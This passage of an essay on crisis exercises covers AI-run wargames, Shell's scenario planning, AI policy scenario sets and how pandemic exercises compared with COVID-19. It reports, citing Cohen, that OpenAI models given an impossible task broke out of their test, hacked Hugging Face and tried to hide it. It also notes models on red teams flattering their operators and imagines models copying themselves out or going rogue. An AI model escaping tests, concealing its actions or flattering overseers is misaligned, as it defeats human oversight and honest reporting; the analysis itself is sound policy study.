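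Organisers can also mix models from different companies. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study of AI systems in a simulated dispute over Greenland, warns that using a single family of models concentrates one geopolitical outlook, and proposes mixing families as a check. This costs little and is worth doing, but the agents in the extraction game came from three companies and still mostly behaved the same way. Three models may therefore add much less variety than three people from different professions.

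### Failures of imagination

*Position* (Matlin, 2026) makes the most cautious argument, that no wargame run with language models should inform policy or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit. The paper names five ways such games can fail: decision laundering, adjudication opacity, role collapse, escalation through adjudication and failure of strategic imagination. The Arctic model's proposal that the UN host an environmental conference may be an example of role collapse, since it served no obvious Russian aim.

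The last of the five matters most for surprise, and the umpire can cause it as easily as the opponent can. Matlin points out that in an open-ended game, a model's words can determine both what an actor attempts and what happens as a result. If a model had umpired Millennium Challenge, it might have ruled that motorcycle couriers were too slow to coordinate a missile attack. Organisers who use a model as the opponent should therefore use a separate umpire, preferably a person. Epstein's experiment with AI umpires is another reason to do so.

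Models may also be too agreeable to make good opponents. In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames. They warn that a model on a red team may confirm its operators' assumptions and hide weaknesses in their plan, because developers train models to be helpful. This habit would be worse in a critic than in an opponent, since a critic's job is to disagree. A ministry that asks a model to review its plan could first insert a few deliberate flaws to test whether the model finds them.

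Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models will ever play matrix games as professionals do, because models hold no grudges, don't forget things as people do and have access to more knowledge than any real official. She adds that when OpenAI models faced an impossible task, they broke out of their test, hacked the company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done, which isn't how a level-headed player behaves. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argued in War on the Rocks in April 2026 that games between models provide data about models, not human behaviour.

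These objections are strong when a model stands in for a foreign president, but weaker when it plays an AI system. If a ministry wants to know what a runaway AI agent might try, it needs data about models, although a model in that role may partly be imitating stories about runaway AI. Cohen's example also counts against the idea that models lack imagination. The Hugging Face hack, much like Van Riper's couriers, was a move the test's designers had not written. The AI adversary's attack on logistics software in CSIS's Red Kraken is another example.

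Perhaps models are more inventive when they have a concrete goal and can tell whether they have met it, and more conventional when asked to play a country such as Russia. That would fit the hack, the dull Arctic adversary and the effect of Red's objective in League and Dawson's game, but these cases differ in too many other ways to settle the question. An organiser could test this by running the same scenario twice, once asking the model to act as a typical cybercriminal and once telling it to keep the stolen AI model online for 48 hours. People who had not seen the instructions would then count the moves the control team had not foreseen.

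Players will want to know why the model acted as it did. In the Arctic game they complained that they couldn't interpret Russia's intentions, and Wolfe suggests having the model record the alternatives it considered and its reasons for rejecting them. Epstein mentions a rule of thumb among practitioners that players accept a defeat if they understand why they lost, though he could not trace it to a published source. A log would help players understand the model's choices, but the reasons it records are not always the ones that produced them. The control team should check the log against the model's moves before using it in the debrief.

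## Scenario planning at Shell and after

Scripts, dice and opponents all surprise players within a single scenario. Scenario planning, which the oil company Shell took up in the early 1970s, instead gives managers several detailed scenarios before anything has gone wrong. They consider how their plans would do in each, and are surprised when a plan that suits one scenario fails in another.

Suppose the ministry wants a law that makes AI companies report the theft of a model within a day. In an exercise, the officials would work through one theft. A scenario planner would instead describe several versions of 2030. In one, two companies own all the strongest models, and the law helps the ministry act quickly. In another, anyone can download a model that is nearly as good, so thieves have little reason to steal one. In a third, AI agents run the companies' security, and the law works only if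 the agents report their own failures. The officials can take their time comparing these worlds, but they don't practise working under time pressure or find out which calls people forget to make.

### How Wack built his scenarios

Pierre Wack, the economist who directed Shell's scenario work from 1971 to 1981, explained it in two articles after he retired. The first, *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), tells planners to look for predetermined elements, events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to arrive. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people at Rishikesh can expect trouble within two days and people at Benares in about a week.

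For Shell, the equivalent of the rain was the position of the oil-producing countries. Wack's team asked how much oil each country had and how much money it could usefully spend. Saudi Arabia had huge reserves but would soon earn more than it could spend, so it had a reason to leave oil in the ground. Indonesia had a large population and needed the money, but lacked Saudi Arabia's reserves. No country had both the oil and the motive to pump as much as importers would want. The planners concluded that producers would hold back supply and prices would rise sharply. The critical uncertainties were when this would happen, how high prices would go and how governments would react.

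Scenario writers can easily skip this analysis and vary only the obvious unknowns, as Wack's team did in 1971. Its four scenarios included one with much higher taxes on oil and one with low economic growth. The set was consistent and covered a wide range, but Shell's top managers could not use it. A ministry would probably learn as little from two scenarios called "fast AI progress" and "slow AI progress".

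The next set of scenarios, in September 1972, challenged the managers' belief that Shell could go on drilling, building refineries and ordering tankers as before. One family of scenarios had a supply crisis in 1975, when an agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. The other family showed managers what would have to happen for their optimism to be justified. In the "three-miracles" scenario, explorers found enough oil in every region at once, producers willingly sold all of it, and no war or accident interrupted supply, although nobody had spare capacity left. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of large enough finds at 30% in each oil region. If there were only three regions and their odds were independent, the chance of large enough finds in all three would be under 3%.

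The presentation impressed top management, but over the following months Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. He decided that he had to change how managers saw the world, because people choose only among actions that make sense within their view of it.

The team therefore used the 1973 scenarios to show each group of managers what it stood to lose. Exploration managers were told that they would lose most of their concessions, and refiners that their industry was about to become low-growth. The team also simulated the oil shock arriving before, during and after an economic downturn. In two "phantom" scenarios, they delayed the shock by five and fifteen years to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared.

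Exercise designers could copy the phantom scenarios. For example, a ministry that has drafted emergency powers against runaway AI agents could work through one in which no such agent appears for fifteen years, and examine what burdens the powers impose in the meantime.

### Wild cards in a scenario set

A scenario follows from causes that planners can trace, so a wild card, which often comes from outside the story, doesn't fit in easily. One solution is to write the scenarios first and then add the same wild card to each, since its effect will depend on the scenario. In Wack's terms, a small war in the Gulf is a crisis rather than a nuisance if no other producer has spare capacity. Likewise, a two-week failure at a large AI provider would be an inconvenience if people used AI to draft letters, but an emergency if it ran hospital admissions.

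One reason to leave wild cards out is that managers may stop listening. Wack warned that if everything in a set of scenarios seems alien to people, they find the set threatening and reject it without considering it. He thought every set needed a "surprise-free" scenario that managers would recognise as their own view, even though such scenarios rarely come true.

NASA's Johnson Space Center had this problem without any wild cards. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises an insider's study of the case. In 2005 a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three futures that accounted for commercial and foreign space programmes. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they replaced the scenarios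 with their own. In 2020 a private company, SpaceX, began carrying NASA's astronauts. One idea from the rejected work, that the centre should link NASA with outside partners, did later shape the centre's alliances.

Another reason is that no list of wild cards is complete, and a plan fitted to five of them may do badly against a sixth. Wack preferred to treat accidents as normal. Builders in the Philippines, for example, make roofs strong because typhoons are frequent, and the only uncertainty is when the next one will hit.

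Putting an event on a list also doesn't mean that anyone will prepare for it. Shell's scenario book of June 1978 mentioned a possible coup in Iran or Saudi Arabia as a political "accident". Michael Jefferson, Shell's chief economist at the time, had suspected since 1976 that Iranians would overthrow the shah, who fled in January 1979. Jefferson (2022) writes in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* that only one colleague on the scenario team agreed with him, and that Wack was among those who took too little notice of the danger.

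### Did the scenarios prepare Shell for 1973?

In October 1973 oil producers began an embargo and cut production, and the price of oil soon quadrupled. In the popular version of the story, only Shell was ready. The management-training website Mind Tools credits the preparations of Shell's planners with lifting the company from the seventh most profitable oil company to the second. Gruetzemacher and colleagues make a milder claim in their paper on Intelligence Rising, writing that scenario planning helped Shell significantly outperform others in the industry.

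Wack claimed less for the scenarios than his admirers do. By his account, only a minority of Shell's decision centres had acted on the 1972 scenarios, and the embargo convinced any managers who still had doubts. The main benefit came afterwards, when Shell's companies from Finland to New Zealand already shared a description of the new situation and could each adapt without waiting for instructions.

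Jefferson's account of the company's scenario books makes the foresight look even more modest. In January 1973 the highest oil price in any scenario was $6.15 a barrel, in one called "Energy Crisis". Jefferson had privately guessed $10 to $12, and says events proved him right. In May the planners circulated a study of a more serious crisis, but described it as "an extreme assumption". Wack's article places "the Rapids", his team's name for the turbulent years ahead, in the 1973 scenarios, whereas Jefferson says the term first appeared in October 1974, a year after the embargo. The idea may predate the name, since Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archive, dates work on the Rapids to 1971.

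Jefferson is not a neutral witness. He joined Shell after the embargo began and thinks Wack received credit that belonged to colleagues. But prices and dates in company documents are better evidence than anyone's memory of their own correct forecasts. Jefferson still calls the use of alternative futures "a huge advantage" to Shell.

Historians also disagree about whether the scenarios changed what Shell did. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, reports that the historian Bretton Fosbrook doubted it, but argues that Wack's papers show the scenarios influenced the company. That influence did not always benefit Shell. Its early scenario work encouraged it to invest in coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 it bought half of a company developing a new type of reactor. It sold its stake in 1981, after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably.

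Other oil companies also expected supply problems. Andersson mentions a BP study that predicted producers would restrict supply, and Turnbull notes that other companies, like Shell, warned governments of shortages. If Shell did better than these companies, foresight alone can't explain the difference. Shell was also unusually decentralised, which Wack thought helped it adjust faster.

Shell also used the scenarios politically. In October 1973 Wack and his colleagues were visiting governments to persuade them that a crisis was likely and that they should save energy. Turnbull argues that Shell hoped these visits would discourage nationalisation and interference in its business. Andersson also treats the scenarios as tools of influence. Shell's interests don't make its warning false, but officials who receive scenarios from a company, including an AI company, should check which policies the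 scenarios favour.

A single success can't show that a method works, particularly when people chose it as an example because it succeeded. A company that wrote good scenarios and then lost money would not have become a standard case in business schools. A fair test would pick companies before a shock, some with scenarios and some without, and compare the investments they made. *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art* (Burt, 2010) found that hardly anyone had followed up Wack's claims with empirical research, although his articles are among the most cited in the field.

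Evidence from other companies is less favorable to scenario planning than Shell's own account. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of climate scenarios published by 24 large Australian companies. Most gave little detail about how the scenarios informed their strategy, and only some could identify a definite change in investment, business model or risk management. Public reports may leave out changes companies prefer to keep private, but the researchers concluded that many were treating the exercise as a formality.

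### What scenarios do to people's judgement

Experiments can isolate the effect of scenarios better than company histories can. Paul Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) studied the ranges that people feel confident will contain an uncertain quantity, which are usually too narrow. Business students who worked with scenarios tended to give wider ranges, which suggests that the scenarios made them less confident. But a wider range is an improvement only if the original was too narrow, since any range can be made wide enough to include the right answer.

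Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) tested management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same facts are presented as a gain or a loss. They found that students who had done scenario planning showed less of this bias and made better decisions. This is encouraging for organisers, although students working on a written case have none of the distractions that officials face in a crisis.

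Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) found that working through scenarios seriously distorted experts' probability estimates. He had experts work through scenarios for different possible futures of a country, such as Quebec seceding from Canada or staying. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The experts most open to different ideas inflated their probabilities the most, because they could imagine how almost anything might happen, and their forecasts did not improve.

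Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. When people judge each way an event could happen separately, their probabilities usually add up to more than the probability they gave the event as a whole. For example, the ministry's officials might be asked how likely it is that an AI model will be stolen in the coming year, first as one question and then route by route, assuming at most one theft will occur.

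| | Asked as one question | Asked route by route |
|---|---|---|
| An employee steals it | | 12% |
| A foreign intelligence service steals it | | 10% |
| Criminals steal it | | 6% |
| The model copies itself out | | 4% |
| Any of these | 20% | 32% |
| No theft | 80% | 80% |
| Total | 100% | 112% |

The officials learned nothing new about thieves, but naming each route made it easier to imagine. The figures total 112%, so something is wrong, but the officials can't tell from the total which figure to change. The original 20% may have been too low because the officials had forgotten about criminals.

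The miracles in Wack's three-miracles scenario all had to happen together, so each one made the scenario less likely, and he presented them as conditions so that managers would notice. A novelist could turn the same three miracles into a smooth story that readers would find more believable with each added event, even though each event would make the story less probable.

Organisers therefore face a dilemma. Without scenarios, people may overlook what later happens. In a January 1971 study with "probabilistic" in its title, Shell's planners could not conceive of oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, according to Jefferson. But vivid scenarios may lead people to overestimate the chance of every outcome they are shown. Suppose an official raises her estimate for rogue AI agents from 5% to 20% after a morning of persuasive scenarios. If the agents appear, her surprise is 2.3 bits instead of 4.3.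 If the real chance was 1%, her new estimate is further from the truth, and she may spend money on the wrong threat.

The simplest remedy is to make people's probabilities add up to 100%. The officials can divide each figure by 112%, which brings theft down to 29% and no theft to 71%, and then discuss whether they believe the result. They can also break down the "no theft" outcome by listing what might make a theft fail, such as an alert colleague or a file too large to copy unnoticed. If they write down their estimates before they read any scenario, the organisers can see how much the scenarios changed those estimates.

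Planners can also limit the harm from wrong probability estimates. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East recommends combining scenarios with flexible strategies and continuous monitoring of actual events. For instance, an airport that expects more passengers can extend its terminal in stages and stop if they don't come.

### Several AI futures at once

Canada's government applied scenario planning to AI in March 2025. The Privy Council Office and a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), ran a one-day workshop in Ottawa where about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered scenarios for 2030. The organisers had sent out the scenarios in advance, so the participants faced no surprises.

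*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) explains how the organisers built the set. They chose three uncertainties: how fast AI capabilities grow, how well people can control the systems, and how many developers are at the frontier. They described five possible paths for capabilities alone, from a stall to exponential growth. With two levels of control and three arrangements of developers, that would give 30 combinations, far too many for one day. The workshop used five:

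- **AI Stall:** AI stays at about its current level but becomes easier to control.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI is more advanced and mostly controllable, but society depends on it in ways that leave it vulnerable.
- **Hypercompetition:** two or more actors control superintelligent AI, which far exceeds human abilities.
- **Hyperpower:** a single actor controls it.
- **Rogue ASI:** nobody controls it.

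Cass-Beggs and da Mota say they selected scenarios that would bring out neglected security risks. That is a sensible use of a day with security officials, but the scenarios are not a sample of likely futures. Three of the five include superintelligence, so the workshop's main recommendation, that governments prepare for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years, partly reflects the choice of scenarios.

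The set also proposes international cooperation in all three superintelligence worlds, but with a different aim in each. In Hypercompetition, countries would cooperate to avoid a war, in Hyperpower to make sure that superintelligence serves humanity, and in the rogue scenario to stop anyone from building an uncontrollable system. A treaty designed for one of these aims might do little for the other two, so cooperation may be less widely useful than the set makes it look.

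Other scenario sets divide up the future differently. RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight futures, which differ mainly in how centralised AGI development is and in who gains power from it. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five, ranging from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* combines six uncertainties into five stories. It replaced a 2023 set because AI had changed so much. The scenarios leave out any UK government action so that officials can add a policy to each story and see what the policy changes.

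The five British scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and GO-Science expects the real future to contain elements of each, so asking officials for probabilities that add up to 100% makes no sense. An organiser who wants odds should ask about a specific event, such as whether a freely downloadable model will match the best commercial one by a given date.

### Writing out how a policy would play

A set of scenarios explores what might happen to any plan, while "scenario scrutiny" tests one plan in detail. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step, the writer has to say what happens next and whether everyone is still acting in their own interest. If somebody would gain by doing something else, the writer has to explain why they don't.

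One of its examples is a law that makes AI companies liable for harm. In the world of the group's *AI 2027* forecast, an American company is using an AI system that speeds up its research fiftyfold but may be misaligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company may lose control of the system if it carries on, and it loses its lead if it stops. The threat of a lawsuit doesn't resolve that choice. The group concedes that liability might work well against other dangers, such as criminal misuse, so the story helps people argue about which danger they have in mind.

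The method also helped its inventors find a mistake of their own. While writing a scenario in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development, they realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it, and gave such a programme more weight in their real policy advice. Writers can decide that a fictional programme succeeds on schedule, so the scenario does not show that a real one would. The group has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lawfare describes as an analysis of a policy path to delaying superintelligence.

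The AI Futures Project compares a successful story to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand but which isn't enough to win the contract. It considers attachment to a single story perhaps the method's biggest risk, and its remedy is to write many scenarios with different starting points. A commenter on its post adds that political leaders often act from ego or whim. A writer who assumes that everyone follows their incentives will miss such moves, but a person playing the leader in an exercise might make one.

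The ministry could try this on its reporting law. A company's security team notices odd network traffic on a Friday. The law gives the company a day to report a theft once it knows of one, so its lawyers advise against looking too closely. The company isn't breaking the law, and the ministry hears nothing for three weeks. The officials could rewrite the law so that the clock starts when a company has reason to suspect a theft. They could also use the weak point in their next exercise, with an inject in which an employee calls the ministry to say her company has decided not to investigate.

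## What pandemic exercises foresaw and missed

Pandemics are a better test of exercises than the 1973 oil shock because we can compare what the exercises found with what happened when COVID-19 arrived. American and British organisers rehearsed deadly outbreaks several times between 2001 and 2019 and recorded what they learned.

### Five rehearsals

In Dark Winter, held in June 2001, former senior officials played the US National Security Council during a smallpox attack. The three meetings covered fourteen simulated days (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Dark Winter*), and journalists questioned the players at mock press conferences. The control team brought worse news to each meeting. By day 13 there were 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, vaccine was running out, and federal and state officials disagreed about how to contain the disease (CIDRAP, *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine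 shortage crippled national response*, 2002). In *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"*, O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002) concluded that the lack of vaccine left leaders few options and that American hospitals could not absorb a sudden rush of patients.

Dark Winter was partly an attempt to persuade. Lakoff explains in *Unprepared* that advocates of biodefence had to convince officials that an unprecedented kind of attack was a serious threat. The designers assumed that each patient would infect about ten others, which critics thought far too many. The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 probably did more than the exercise to make the US government buy enough smallpox vaccine for the whole population, and that vaccine was no use against a coronavirus.

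Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, tested people who would have to run a real response. More than 950 took part over three days, mostly from their usual workplaces by email and telephone. In the starting scenario, described in Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the UK was in week seven of an influenza pandemic that could affect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths, and the vaccine it had ordered had not arrived. Play centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. As the number of patients and deaths exceeded what local services could handle, players had to consider mass burials and which patients hospitals should stop treating. Local officials doubted that care homes could take everyone the hospitals planned to discharge. Public Health England concluded that British plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope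 with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

Clade X, a one-day exercise in Washington in May 2018, had a live audience of 150 and a public internet stream. The players, most of them former senior officials, again formed a National Security Council. Inglesby, who helped design both this exercise and Dark Winter, writes that in the first inject a new respiratory virus had caused small outbreaks in Frankfurt and Caracas. Players later learned that somebody had engineered the virus deliberately. RAND's Viral Uplift also used an artificial virus, but one released by accident. By the end of the Clade X scenario, 150 million people had died worldwide. The organisers drew six policy goals from the day, which NTI's *Risky Business* reprints. The first was to be able to produce vaccines and drugs for a new disease quickly.

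The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. In the scenario, the bird flu H7N9 had begun to spread between people, according to a City of Chicago briefing (2019). Air travellers carried it out of China, and the first American case appeared in Chicago. When the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic 47 days later, the forecast was 110 million Americans ill and 586,000 dead, according to the New York Times summary in Political Wire's *Government Exercise Warned of Pandemic Last Year* (2020).

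The HHS findings were mostly about money, authority and supplies. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings* (2020) warned that the federal government had too little money set aside for a severe pandemic, and that its plans did not explain how it would organise itself with HHS in charge. American factories could not make enough protective equipment, needles or syringes. Agencies competed over who was in charge, and hospitals struggled to find out what was in the stockpile, according to a New York Times report reprinted by Pulse Uganda as *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded*. Cities and states made their own decisions about closing schools.

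The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran Event 201 in New York on 18 October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. The players came from business, government and public health. In the scenario, a new coronavirus passed from pigs to people in Brazil, and people with mild symptoms could spread it. No vaccine was available in the first year, and 65 million people had died after eighteen months. The injects covered shortages of medical supplies, the collapse of travel and trade, financial trouble and false information online. The center's *About the Event 201 exercise* concludes that governments and companies would have to work together to close the gaps.

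### How the findings compare with COVID-19

The sixth exercise in this comparison, Exercise Alice, was much smaller. It was held in London in February 2016 and dealt with MERS, a deadly disease caused by another coronavirus. Its scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts, according to *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

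| What happened in COVID-19 | Where it had come up | What followed before 2020 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments needed emergency powers | Cygnus | British officials drafted a pandemic bill, later the basis of the Coronavirus Act | Foreseen and acted on |
| Protective equipment ran short | Alice, Crimson Contagion | The UK had an influenza stockpile but struggled to distribute it | Foreseen and partly acted on |
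| Officials were unsure who was in charge | Dark Winter, Crimson Contagion | US plans still did not settle it in 2019 | Foreseen and ignored |
| Care homes could not cope | Cygnus | Work on social care remained unfinished | Foreseen and ignored |
| People without symptoms spread the disease | Alice discussed isolating them; Event 201 had mild cases | Nobody completed the quarantine plan that Alice called for | Partly foreseen and ignored |
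| False information spread widely | Event 201 | About ten weeks remained | Foreseen too late |
| Governments ordered lockdowns | No British exercise | Ministers discussed keeping people at home, then dropped it | Not rehearsed in the UK |
| Schools closed for months | Crimson Contagion raised closures, but not how long they might last | Little time remained | Mostly not foreseen |

It would be harsh to say that officials ignored the last two exercises. HHS dated its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first case. That left too little time to build a syringe factory. Officials had much longer to address the confusion over authority, because Dark Winter's players had argued about federal and state powers eighteen years earlier. Leadership of the American response still passed from the health secretary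 to the vice-president in February 2020, and the disaster agency FEMA took over operations in March.

The table makes the exercises look more accurate than they were because it leaves out warnings about events that didn't happen, such as the deliberate attacks in Dark Winter and Clade X. Admiral Nimitz's praise for the Naval War College games has the same flaw. The table also doesn't account for how seriously players treated each point, so a topic discussed for five minutes counts the same as one discussed for an afternoon.

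The organisers got the scale of deaths about right, though they planned for a different disease. Cygnus assumed 200,000 to 400,000 extra British deaths, and more than 230,000 people in the UK died with COVID-19 by the end of 2023. Crimson Contagion assumed 586,000 American deaths, about half the real total. These comparisons are rough because the real deaths occurred over several years and despite lockdowns and vaccines.

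### Too close to the plan

Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK COVID-19 Inquiry, concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was for influenza, and the government virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived. The strategy was mainly for coping with a disease that would spread whatever anyone did, whereas South Korea and Taiwan assumed they could stop a new virus with testing, contact tracing and quarantine.

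Cygnus could not have exposed that difference, because it opened in week seven, when the virus was already everywhere and players had no chance to try to stop it. The scenario was also close to the worst case that British planners already used, and the planning team gave participants time to learn it and train for it. Some organisations wrote their plans in the months before the exercise. This preparation was reasonable for a test of influenza plans, but it meant the main event surprised almost nobody.

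Hallett found that no exercise in any of the four UK nations had simulated a new infectious disease on the scale of a pandemic. As a result, nobody had practised mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown. Exercise Alice simulated a coronavirus outbreak and Exercise Cygnus an influenza pandemic, but no one at the health department or Public Health England combined the two scenarios and asked how the country would slow a new disease that spread as widely as influenza.

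The gap between them was about nineteen doublings, from the 50 confirmed cases at the end of Alice to half the UK's population, or about 33 million people. British cases were doubling every three to four days in March 2020, and at that pace nineteen doublings take roughly two months, though a real epidemic would slow down before it reached half the population. Nobody had rehearsed those two months, when a government can still choose between containing a disease and living with it.

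An extra inject on the first morning of Cygnus might have helped. A laboratory could have reported that the virus was not influenza, that the stockpiled antiviral drugs did not work on it, and that no vaccine would arrive that year. The players would then have had to decide which parts of their plans still applied. This would have been a fundamental surprise to anyone who believed that "pandemic" meant influenza, yet specialists had known about dangerous coronaviruses since SARS in 2003.

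Influenza was still a sensible choice for any one exercise, since it had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. The mistake was to use it for every national-scale exercise. Hallett accepts that no exercise will match the emergency that eventually comes, but she recommends that outside experts act as a red team during planning and ask "what if" questions before the scenario is final.

AI exercises can have the same gap. A ministry might run one session on a stolen model and another on a runaway AI agent, each with its own plan, and never ask what it would do if the stolen model became the runaway agent. Organisers could look for these combinations by comparing old scenarios, which takes much less work than inventing new ones.

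### Findings that nobody carried out

Cygnus succeeded as a test. It used little surprise but still produced the correct and unwelcome finding that the UK could not cope with a severe pandemic. The exercise's design had little to do with what happened next.

1. In February 2017 a committee of the National Security Council discussed pandemic influenza. Nobody mentioned the central finding of Cygnus. The ministers did agree to consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and to study more radical ways of slowing transmission.
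2. In March 2017 officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board. Its work plan left out all three of those points.
3. The board was due to finish in early 2018. By April that year ministers were promising an update in early 2019.
4. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal then took over its staff and attention. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and the committee above it never met again after February 2017.
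5. The board next met on 23 January 2020, when the virus was already spreading in China.

In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete. Scotland kept its own list, and 8 of its 22 recommendations were incomplete when the pandemic struck. The health department, DHSC, later wrote in *About Exercise Cygnus* that it had "taken forward" actions on all 22 lessons. That can be true even though 14 were incomplete, because officials can take an action forward for years without finishing it. Hallett complains that this sort of wording disguised unfinished work.

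Exercise Alice ended with twelve actions, including a plan for expanding testing, a briefing on how South Korea had handled MERS, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation, but nobody was assigned to carry them out. Nobody wrote the briefing on South Korea, and the health department acknowledged in September 2020 that knowing more about the Asian response might have led it to start building testing systems earlier.

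Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to press for action. The Local Government Association, which represents the councils that run social care, saw the Cygnus report only after another party's lawsuit in 2020. It did not learn until 2022 that Alice had taken place. Its chief executive told the Inquiry that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning.

Setting up the board may have done some harm by making people feel that the problem was being handled. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, said he had found it reassuring that a structure existed to deal with the findings.

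Officials had reasons for delay. Hospital beds and care staff cost money every year, and a pandemic might not have come for decades. Leaving the European Union looked like a much closer emergency, and the work on it wasn't wasted. Oliver Dowden, a minister at the time, argued that it had made the government "match fit", since the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to the pandemic response. Hallett nevertheless believes that the UK would have been far better prepared if it had applied the lessons of its exercises. She is probably right about social care and hospital capacity, which any severe pandemic would have strained, but it is less clear for testing and quarantine, because those ideas came from Alice and were not the focus of Cygnus.

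A more surprising inject would not have fixed any of this. If players already agree that care homes will be overwhelmed, a more dramatic version of the same news only makes them agree more strongly. Nobody had a budget and a deadline for fixing the problem, and nobody was checking progress. Hallett recommends that governments publish a report within three months of each exercise and, within six months, an action plan that names who will do what.

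Organisers can at least stop the next exercise from hiding problems that an earlier one found and nobody has fixed. Suppose the ministry's first exercise on the stolen AI model showed that nobody had an out-of-hours number for the company's security team, and a year later nobody has one still. In the second exercise, players should be unable to call the team at night. Giving them the number to keep play moving would hide the gap, just as the ambassador's call could.

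### Did countries that exercised more do better?

The evidence is too weak to show whether exercises helped countries in the COVID-19 pandemic. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which scores preparedness and counts exercises as one small part of it, ranked the United States first and the UK second. Both then had more deaths per capita than many countries ranked far below them. But when Ledesma and colleagues (2023) adjusted for age and uncounted deaths, countries with higher scores had generally done better, although the United States was a conspicuous exception. A comparison that depends so much on how deaths are measured reveals little about the effect of exercises alone.

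Australia and New Zealand also rehearsed for influenza rather than a coronavirus. Australia's four-day exercise in 2006 opened with sick passengers arriving on an international flight, according to its *National Pandemic Influenza Exercise* report. The *Report on Exercise Cruickshank* lists 17 objectives and 68 performance indicators for New Zealand's exercise. Both countries kept deaths very low in the first two years of COVID-19, so practising for influenza doesn't necessarily lead to a poor response. But both are islands with few ways in, and their governments closed the borders early. The UK is also an island, but it has far more traffic.

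South Korea had a MERS outbreak in 2015 and Taiwan had a SARS outbreak in 2003, and afterwards both could expand testing quickly. Real outbreaks persuade politicians to spend money in a way that the Cygnus exercise did not.

South Korea also provides the best anecdote in favour of exercises. On 17 December 2019, about two dozen of its specialists worked through a scenario in which a family returned from China with an unexplained pneumonia. The inject closely matched the real event. The specialists developed a way to identify the unknown virus and used it when the first real suspected case appeared in January, as Reuters reported in March 2020. But their agency had spent four years rebuilding itself after MERS, so it might have responded well without the exercise.

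A comparison within one country would avoid many of these problems. Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums, the groups of local services that plan for emergencies, took part in Cygnus. Researchers could compare how those 8 managed care homes and deaths in spring 2020 with how the other 34 did. The 8 may already have been keener or better organised, so researchers would also need to check how good their plans were before 2016.

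### Exercises since COVID-19

The UK's Exercise Pegasus in autumn 2025 switched to a different disease, a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to the government's statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025). Most enteroviruses cause mild illness, but some lead to meningitis or paralysis. Players could not simply reuse the influenza plan or rely on their memories of COVID-19. The exercise still covered only one disease, though ministers argued that the lessons would apply to others. NHS England is writing response plans for different routes of transmission, starting with diseases that spread through the air, according to its *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*.

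Pegasus also started earlier in the outbreak than Cygnus. Its three main days, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, covered emergence, containment and mitigation, which filled the gap between Alice and Cygnus, at least on paper. But the government had announced these phases and dates to Parliament, as Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th September 2025* (2025) records. Anyone who saw that mitigation came after containment could work out that containment was going to fail. Officials who expect that have less reason to try hard, and they may come away believing that stopping a virus is hopeless, which was the assumption that hurt the UK in 2020. The organisers could have announced only the dates and prepared a second version of the last day in case the players contained the virus.

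Seventeen local resilience forums took part in a preparatory tabletop, Exercise Solaris, and complained of inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources. Organisers planned to use their feedback in designing Pegasus, according to The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*. This is a good way to make injects relevant, but it favours problems that local officials already know about, so it would not have produced the question that nobody asked in Alice and Cygnus.

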